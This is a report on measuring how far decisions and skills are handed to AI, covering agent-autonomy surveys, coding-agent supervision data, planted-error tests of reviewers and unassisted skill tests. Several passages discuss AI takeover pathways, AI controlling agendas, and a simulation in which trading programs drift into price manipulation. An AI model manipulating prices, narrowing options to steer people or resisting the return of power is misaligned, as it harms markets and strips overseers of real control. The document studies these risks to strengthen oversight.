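Official authority is easier to record than actual influence. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses economists' distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, the effective power to do so. It proposes checking whether frontline workers may act on AI recommendations themselves, whether the system sends its output to them or to their supervisors, and what happens when a person and the AI disagree. These checks can reveal a shift of power between people that measuring the share of decisions made by AI would miss. If a bank starts sending its system's recommendations to managers instead of loan officers, the officers lose authority even though AI makes no more decisions than before. But the checks cover official arrangements, which may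 differ from practice. For example, a company can have a procedure for disagreements that nobody uses.

### Why the share of users answers a different question

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. In the first, everyone uses AI to correct their spelling. In the second, one employee runs an AI system that sets 10,000 prices every night. AI use is 100% in the first company and 0.1% in the second, but only the second has handed over any decisions worth counting. Surveys such as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) cover the proportion of British businesses and staff that use AI and how often they use it. These figures help show where companies may be delegating decisions, but companies can inflate them, as the section on gaming explains.

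The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked firms the more useful question of what their AI agents are allowed to do. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

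| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

In the wider group of 196 respondents, 86% used AI. A headline about AI in British finance could therefore accurately use either 86% or 2%. The 2% represents about two firms, so one more firm would raise it by half. The rows overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent.

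According to CIO Dive, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms. The samples differ, but much of the gap between 58% and 2% probably comes from different definitions of "autonomy". If any agent that acts within rules counts as autonomous, the British figure is at least 46%.

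Changes in the denominator can also mislead. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% of those, or about 13% of all use cases, were semi-autonomous. The table above gives shares of firms, so its figures are not directly comparable with these shares of use cases.

None of these figures measures the share of decisions handed to AI. Either of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents might use them to settle a million cases a day or only to schedule meetings. The survey does show that no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs,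 Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own.

People who keep the final choice may still hand earlier stages of a decision to AI. The same article reports that only 24% of the surveyed firms understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. A trader who picks from a list ranked by such a system still makes the final choice, but can't easily tell what the system left out.

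Regulators expect these limits to loosen. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, as saying that relying on a person to oversee all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". Asking the same firms the survey's question about permissions every year, with the same wording, would show how quickly the limits loosen.

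### Who decides in coding sessions

The most direct measurement of delegated decisions comes from software development. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session's transcript. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

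On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt set off about ten actions by Claude, and occasionally more than 100. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

A single percentage combining the two would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with five planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, a user at the average rates would make 3.5 of the first and 4 of the second, or 30% of all 25. If the classifier had grouped the same execution work into five larger decisions, the user would have made 4.5 out of 10, or 45%, with no change in anyone's behavior.

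Averaging the shares from each session gives small and large sessions equal weight. A user might make both planning decisions in a small session and 8 of 20 in a large one. The average of the two shares is 70%, but the user made only 10 of the 22 planning decisions, or 45%. An indicator should include the pooled share beside the average, especially if people hand over a larger share of decisions in long projects.

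More skilled users delegated more. Sessions by users whom the classifier rated as experts had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. They also reached verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often. An expert who knows what to ask for can leave more of the work to Claude and still get the intended result. This supports the objection that adoption figures don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones, and it's a reason to record planning separately from execution. It doesn't show what happens to experts' own skills after years of delegation, which unassisted tests would measure better.

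The classifiers' labels are hard to check, partly because some sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records and found that more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. But the automatic records can't show whose idea a change was, and two models may make the same mistakes.

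The data leave out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. If it made up a third of all sessions and people made 10% of the planning decisions there, their average share of these decisions across all sessions would fall from 70% to 50%. If companies moved their most routine work out of interactive sessions, the published share could even rise while people decided less overall.

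### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

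Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching for trouble. The reasons for interrupting fit that interpretation. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Still, users interrupted only 9% of turns, which at ten actions per turn is about one interruption for every 110 actions. Whether that's enough depends on whether people interrupt at the right moments, which the rate doesn't measure.

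These figures compare users by experience, not by date. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, and may have been more willing to trust the tool from the start. The average can also move in the opposite direction from everyone's habits. If 100 experienced users let Claude run freely in 40% of sessions, 100 new ones do so in 20%, and all have the same number of sessions, the average is 30%. When another 200 new users join, it falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so this problem arises in practice. An indicator should follow the same group of users over time.

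The second dataset covers nearly a million tool calls made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in harder work, at 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

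The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Claude made the classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But Anthropic also notes that some customers may have people review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make the true figure higher.

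Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. The category also leaves out some important actions. A series of small edits to a benefits system might change who receives money even though each edit is easy to undo, while sending a customer an email counts as irreversible. Technical reversibility is still useful information, and few other sources record it.

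Both Anthropic studies describe one company's products. Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. A judge or a doctor often can't check a recommendation without redoing the work, so supervising agents by occasionally interrupting them may not work there. Anthropic has also released more capable models since data collection for both studies ended. It sells these agents, so its advice against requiring approval for every action deserves some scepticism, even though Breeden makes a similar point as a regulator.

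### A public count of automated decisions

The European Union already collects data on individual decisions in one field, content moderation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, for instance by removing a post. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It classes 43% of the decisions, roughly 9 million a day, as fully automated.

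This is much closer to the desired indicator than any usage survey, because it counts decisions and the law requires platforms to report them. But "fully automated" can include simple filters as well as AI, and the remaining 57% can include cases in which software found the post, proposed the penalty and left a person to click a button. If a person spent one minute on each of those 12 million daily decisions, the work would take about 25,000 people working eight hours a day. Platforms could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting how long reviewers spend on each decision.

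The database also omits decisions to leave a post alone. If an automated system examines a billion posts and restricts a million, the database includes only the million restrictions. Counting statements also gives the same weight to removing a duplicate advertisement as to closing a newspaper's account.

### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

Counting every decision equally can reverse a comparison between two organisations. Suppose each makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 950 are routine, with a weight of 1, and 50 are major, with a weight of 100. Each organisation's total weight is 950 + 50 × 100, or 5,950.

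Suppose two organisations each face 950 routine decisions and 50 major ones, and each major decision is weighted as 100 routine ones. In organisation A, AI makes 900 routine decisions and 5 major ones, which is 90.5% of all decisions (905/1,000) but 23.5% of the weighted total (1,400/5,950). In organisation B, AI makes 400 routine decisions and 40 major ones, which is 44% of all decisions (440/1,000) but 74% of the weighted total (4,400/5,950). A has delegated about twice as much as B by a simple count, but B has delegated about three times as much as A when decisions are weighted by stakes.

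The choice of weight decides which organisation looks worse:

| Weight of a major decision | AI's share in A | AI's share in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 44% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 23.5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 11.6% | 79% |

AI makes 500 more routine decisions in A and 35 more major ones in B, so B ranks above A only if a major decision counts for more than about 14 routine ones (500/35). Someone who thinks a major decision matters at least 20 times as much as a routine one can conclude that B has delegated more without settling on an exact weight. Publishing the share at several weights lets readers see whether their disagreement about stakes affects the answer. Publishing the routine and major shares separately is simpler and should come first.

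The weights could reflect the money involved, the number of people affected or the time it would take to undo a mistake. These criteria can conflict. Refusing one person asylum involves little money but may be impossible to undo, while a large purchase of office furniture is easy to reverse. The organisation that makes the decisions shouldn't set the weights alone, because it could lower its weighted share of decisions handed to AI by classing more of those decisions as routine.

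Small decisions can also have high stakes when taken together. If one model refuses 900 loans by the same pattern, it may shut a whole neighbourhood out of credit even though no single refusal looks major. Analysts should therefore group decisions that follow from the same model or rule and assess the stakes of each group as a whole.

### Who can settle a collective decision

Members of parliaments, boards and committees decide as a group, so counting the individual choices AI makes doesn't show who can determine the result. Moon and Boudreaux address this problem with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves.

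Three proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle a decision), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems). In a seven-member council that decides by majority vote, any four members can settle a question when everyone votes independently, so there are 35 minimal coalitions.

Now suppose two members always vote as the same AI system recommends. The AI in effect controls two votes, so three actors, the AI and two other members, can settle the question. With three followers, the AI and one other member are enough, and with four, the AI can settle the question alone.

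| Members who follow the same AI | Actors in the smallest decisive coalition | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, how many include the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI can win nearly every vote before its followers form a majority. If everyone else votes by coin toss, an ordinary member is on the winning side 66% of the time. An AI with two followers wins 81% of the time, one with three wins 94%, and one with four always wins. With three followers, the other four members can defeat it only if they all vote against it.

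All seven members remain human, and the attendance list, the voting rule and the number of human signatures stay the same as control moves to the AI. To find out which members follow the AI, a researcher could ask each of them for a view before showing them its advice. If a member initially disagrees with the AI on 40 out of 100 questions and switches to the AI's answer on 36 of those 40, they give way in 90% of disagreements. Some of those switches may be sensible, since good advice should change minds, but a member who gives way just as often when the advice is wrong counts as a follower here.

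Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, organisations remove people from decision-making roles, as when the council lets an automated system decide planning applications. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and change who belongs to the decisive groups. The council's followers are an informal case, since nobody gave the AI a vote. In agenda control, AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide.

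An AI system can control the agenda without changing coalition sizes or democracy ratings. If it narrows the options to two budgets and the seven members vote on them independently, the smallest decisive coalition still has four people. Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people never learn about the options that the AI left out. As a precaution, Boudreaux writes down some ideas before asking a model anything. Coding agents already often propose options to their users. When Claude Code stops work on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has drawn up. A fair account would credit Claude with proposing the options, even though the user chooses between them.

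The same reasoning applies to companies that never hold a vote together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. If four of seven large lenders rely on one model, they may all withdraw credit on the same morning, though each has made its own decision. Separate systems can also act together. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at Wharton, an American business school, in which trading programs that didn't communicate could drift into manipulating prices just by responding to one another's trades. In such cases, counting each program as an independent actor would make power look more widely spread than it is.

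The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The council reaches this state for its own votes when it has four followers. A human dictatorship also meets this condition, as does a committee that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition is the full membership and every member has a veto. An analyst therefore has to check the coalition's size and who is in it before concluding that people have lost anything.

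The end state is not necessarily permanent, since the council's four followers could start to disagree with the AI at the next meeting. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a society might find it much harder to reverse course. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly and complicated. The mathematics measures only how close a group is to having one centre of power, so evidence about reversal has to come from other sources.

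Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. If officials check only that people hold the votes, the council will meet any minimum, even if four of its members follow the AI. A useful minimum would count only people who can be shown to disagree with the AI when they have reason to.

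### Testing whether approval is real

People still sign off on many decisions that have been delegated to AI. A clerk who must approve every AI recommendation formally belongs to every decisive coalition, but has no effect on the result if they never refuse one. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control if the role becomes "rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option".

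The approval rate can't distinguish careful review from random refusal. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for the permission requests that AI agents make to their users. Suppose 70 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 70 and approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses 7% at random also approves 93%, but stops only about five of the harmful requests.

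Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, but this measure is ambiguous for a similar reason. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch every error, they override it 10% of the time. A fall to 2% could mean that the system now makes a fifth as many errors, or that reviewers catch only a fifth of them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures favour the first explanation, though they don't show how many errors people missed.

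Planting known errors resolves the ambiguity. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests the basic idea, and a working version would go roughly like this:

1. Experts prepare cases in which the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong, at several levels of difficulty.
2. The organisation mixes them at random into the reviewers' normal work, with a safeguard that stops an approved error from taking effect.
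3. It records how many planted errors the reviewers refuse, and how many sound recommendations they refuse as well.
4. It subtracts the second rate from the first.

Subtracting the refusal rate on sound cases matters because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. A reviewer who refuses 80% of the planted errors and 5% of the sound cases scores 75 points, while one who refuses 7% of all cases at random scores about zero.

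Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, it narrows to about 53% to 67%. Planting 200 errors is easy for a bank with millions of transactions but hard for a court with a few hundred serious cases a year. Frequent planted errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, but if only one case in a thousand contains a planted error, a test with 200 errors requires 200,000 cases.

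Reviewers can score low without being careless, because they may have only ten seconds per case or no access to the file behind the recommendation. Running part of the test with more time or more information would show which of these is the problem. Approving everything can also be reasonable when the system is nearly always right. *The social consequences of AI delegation* stresses that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reveal options people would not otherwise have considered, so decisions made with AI should be compared with how well people decided before. But if reviewers add nothing, the organisation should record the decisions as delegated and stop counting the signatures as human control.

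The test can miss two problems mentioned in the reply to the forum post. Reviewers may keep quiet for fear of liability, and organisations may respond slowly to a correctly reported problem. Testers can measure part of that delay by timing how long the organisation would have taken to stop the action after a reviewer flagged a planted error. Silence is harder to measure, but testers could use an anonymous questionnaire straight after the test to ask reviewers which cases worried them, then compare the answers with the cases reviewers formally refused.

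Planted errors also test only whether reviewers catch bad proposals. To test whether they notice omissions, testers could remove a good option from the AI's list and see whether anyone asks for it. Reviewers who catch 90% of wrong recommendations but never notice a missing option are still letting the AI decide which options they consider.

Finally, the method needs cases with a right answer, such as a wrong sum in a loan file. There is no right answer to how many bad loans a bank should accept, or how many innocent people a police force may stop to catch one suspect. For decisions like these, testers can ask the people responsible to state their goal before they see the AI's proposal, and later check whether the organisation pursued that goal or the AI's proposal.

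## Testing whether people can still work without AI

An unassisted test takes AI away to find out whether people could still do the work if the system stopped. Planted errors only show whether people catch an AI system's mistakes while they work with it.

### Stopping a system and coping without it

Switching a system off, doing its task unaided and keeping the organisation running in the meantime are separate abilities. An operator at a town's water plant can switch off the automatic controls in a moment. Somebody then has to set the valves and chemical doses by hand, and the town needs enough people who can do this to cover nights and weekends until the controls are back on.

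OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company manages its models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one measure ends the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The measure covers only research jobs, which hospitals and banks don't rely on. It shows that OpenAI can stop a model, but not whether anyone could manage without one. If a hospital scheduled surgery with AI, an equally fast stop would leave staff to rebuild the day's list by hand.

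Aviation has faced this problem for much longer. In June 2009 the autopilot of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots couldn't cope after the sudden loss of automation. They put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the Atlantic within five minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

People who can't manage without an AI system may also be unwilling to shut it down. A minister with the legal power to shut down a system may not dare to do so if benefit payments would end the same day. Any published estimate of how long it takes to halt a system should therefore also state how long its users could carry on without it.

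### What an unassisted test needs

A convincing test has five parts:

1. **Baseline.** Measure unaided performance before AI arrives, or as early as possible.
2. **Withdrawal.** Take AI away for long enough that people do the task instead of waiting for AI to come back.
3. **Comparison group.** Over the same months, measure similar people who have never used AI for the task.
4. **Realistic load.** Keep the number, difficulty and pace of cases close to those of an ordinary day.
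5. **Repetition.** Repeat the test in the same way at fixed intervals, so that one bad month doesn't pass for a trend.

The comparison group matters because performance can change for reasons other than AI. Suppose unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 72% at hospitals that adopted AI, and from 80% to 77% at hospitals that didn't. Three points of the 8-point fall would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is 5 points.

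Testers need to decide in advance how much work to assign. Doctors who read 100 scans a day with AI may manage only 60 without it. A test with 60 scans measures their skill at a manageable workload, while a test with 100 measures how they would perform on the first day of an outage. Both tests are useful, but a score on one doesn't predict a score on the other.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

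The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence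 interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the measured differences don't explain the fall in the detection rate. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, which should have raised it, because men have more adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower in the second period before any adjustment, and 31% lower after adjusting for sex, age and other factors.

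Unmeasured factors are more worrying. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Each period covered only three months, so the season could have affected the results. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the patients examined without AI were chosen at random once the centres had it. If patients who were more likely to have adenomas tended to get AI, the detection rate among the others would have fallen without any loss of skill.

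Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched patients between 2021 and 2023, but only the 2,356 examined without AI show how well doctors detect adenomas unaided. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that reveals small, persistent changes. In a simple version with a target detection rate of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each that finds none subtracts 0.25, so a doctor whose rate slips to 22% loses 3 points every 100 examinations. In the examinations without AI, doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or more improved over time, and the others showed no significant change.

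The closest thing to a true withdrawal test is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), in which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more was 29.7% before AI and 30.0% after its removal.

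| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| Timing | Before AI arrived, and while the centres used it for other patients | Over three years, with AI in half of the rooms | Before AI arrived and after its removal |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Result | Fall from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No significant change |

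Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between Norway and Poland. A doctor who had AI on Monday may search less actively without it on Tuesday, but recover the habit once AI is permanently removed. Zhou cites an experiment that lends this some support, since doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. But the Japanese centre also used AI alongside ordinary examinations, so timing alone can't explain why detection there held up.

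Ordinary learning may have hidden a loss from AI use in the Japanese study. If doctors would normally have gained 2 points over three years but AI use prevented that gain, their results would have looked stable. Neither that study nor the Norwegian one had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

The size of the growths is another possible explanation. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Much of the loss may therefore have been in small growths, which the Norwegian measure partly ignores.

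Chance could account for the rest of the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists' unaided detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the 95% range includes a fall to about 23%. A true fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both sets of results. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that unaided detection can dip while AI is in routine use, but weak evidence that the loss lasts. A good test would measure unaided detection both during routine AI use and afterward.

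### How many cases a test needs

Small tests miss small losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many cases:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, the bracketed sum is 0.203 + 0.189, or 0.393 before rounding, and the squared difference is 0.0009. That gives about 3,400 examinations before AI and the same number after. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 in each group, slightly more than the researchers had. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points takes about 14,000 in each group, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of examinations needed.

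Before introducing AI, the four Polish centres recorded 265 examinations a month. At that pace, 3,400 examinations would take 13 months, and the full comparison would take more than two years.

The formula also shows how far to trust a result of "no change". Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each of two groups, experienced and inexperienced, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so the study had its intended power only when the two groups, 13 endoscopists in all, were combined. The inexperienced group performed 678 examinations before AI and 476 after its removal, so the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point fall from 30% in that group.

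Studying more patients can't fully make up for studying few doctors. One experienced Norwegian endoscopist went from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% is based on only 47 examinations. With six people in a group, the average depends heavily on who takes part. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results removes the permanent differences between doctors, but a national indicator would still need many more than 13 doctors.

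Testing doctors without AI can also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 270 fewer people if they did 3,400 examinations without AI. Testing doctors on recorded videos with known growths avoids this harm and gives every doctor the same cases. But videos can't test how well a doctor moves the camera or concentrates through a full day, so a hospital could test often with videos and rarely with real examinations.

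### Skills lost and skills never learned

The Polish doctors had learned to work without AI long before it arrived. Younger people may never learn to, and a test that compares each person with their own past performance can't detect that.

Suppose a company has 100 programmers who can each fix 80% of a standard set of faults without AI. Every year ten of them retire, and their ten replacements, who trained with AI, can each fix 50%. After five years the average has fallen to 65%, although nobody has lost any skill. To detect this decline early, the company would have to give every year's recruits the same test after the same time in the job, say twelve months.

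A trial that Anthropic published in January 2026 shows how such a gap can start. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers worked with a programming library that was new to them, and a random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had finished the work only about two minutes faster, a difference that chance could explain.

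The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Anthropic thinks the engineers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Among the engineers with AI, those who asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more, while those who left the work to AI averaged under 40%. These groups had only two to seven members each, who chose how to use AI, so the pattern needs further research.

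*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar trials with a total of 1,222 participants. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip problems and were not penalized for wrong answers.

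| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The trial kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the group without AI, which left the group without AI with stronger participants. The improved trial excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became too small to distinguish from chance.

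Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions, so these results mainly reflect practice and effort. In the improved trial, the two groups solved 79% and 83% of the problems they attempted, and skipped problems account for the rest of the gap. A test should therefore record skipped problems separately from wrong answers. An organisation can address low effort by giving staff a reason to try, but staff who try and fail need training.

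Results in the improved trial also varied with how people used AI, much as they did in Anthropic's. The 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. All the tests came right after AI was removed, so the trials can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

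Results from inexperienced endoscopists in Norway show how hard it is to measure learning over a longer period. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal. Most of the remaining gain disappears after adjustment for differences between patients, even though the endoscopists had gained about 17 months of experience. Perhaps they had already reached the level at which trainees stop improving, or perhaps AI replaced practice that would have made them better. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

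### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into a problem that could spoil many unassisted tests while studying how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. It asked 57 developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on.

More developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

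Refusals like these are an ambiguous sign of dependence. METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests reluctance rather than inability. To separate the two, researchers could offer developers different rates of pay at random. The share who accept at each rate would show how reluctant developers are to work without AI, and the quality of their work would show whether those who accept still have the skill. The extra pay people demand for working without AI would also be a useful indicator if somebody recorded it every year.

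Refusals to take the test also distort the result. Suppose 70 of 100 developers can finish 90% of their tasks without AI, and the other 30 can finish 50%. The true average is 78%. If 20 of those 30 refuse, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 85%. As dependence grows and more people refuse, the published score can improve while ability falls.

Reporting the refusal rate beside the score helps keep readers from mistaking the average of those who took the test for the average of everyone asked. Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest possible averages for the whole group. Suppose 20 of 100 people refuse, and the other 80 finish 85% of the tasks on average. The average for all 100 would be 68% if those who refused would have finished nothing, and 88% if they would have finished everything. When refusals make this range too wide, the test can no longer show whether ability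 has changed.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Choosing the tasks stops developers from holding back the ones they dread, but doesn't persuade anyone to join. Airlines don't have this recruitment problem because pilots must pass regular simulator checks to keep flying. Instructors can simulate a failure of the autopilot or an instrument without warning, under a realistic workload and without risk to passengers. Hospitals and grid operators could similarly require people in certain jobs to take short tests without AI, and count the time as working hours.

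### Keeping an organisation running

Skilled people aren't enough if there are too few of them for the work. Consider an insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day. Its staff can process 1,100 a day with AI and 400 by hand. A five-day outage leaves 3,000 claims waiting, and the insurer then clears only 100 extra a day, so it needs another 30 days to catch up. In general:

days to recover = days of outage × (arrivals − capacity by hand) / (capacity with AI − arrivals)

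If the staff could process 700 claims a day by hand, recovery would take 15 days. Spare capacity matters just as much. An insurer that could still process 400 claims a day by hand would need 300 days to recover from the same outage if it had used AI to cut its staff until it could process only 1,010 a day with AI.

The formula assumes that AI comes back. If the insurer wanted to stop using it permanently, it would need two and a half times as many staff to process 1,000 claims by hand, and time to recruit and train the extra people. That staffing figure matters more for retained choice than the formula's result, and the insurer can calculate it without waiting for an outage.

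AI outages provide evidence that doesn't depend on volunteers. An organisation can record when each outage began and ended, how much work staff completed, how many errors they made and when they cleared the backlog. Comparing those hours with the same hours in other weeks gives a rough measure of dependence. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper that found ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied and in the gap between buying and selling prices.

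Short outages are hard to interpret because people may wait them out. If traders postpone their research for two hours, trading volume changes even though they could have done the research themselves. Others switch to a different AI model, and the log records a successful recovery even though nobody worked unaided. Each record should therefore distinguish between work that staff did by hand, work they did with another system, and work they put off.

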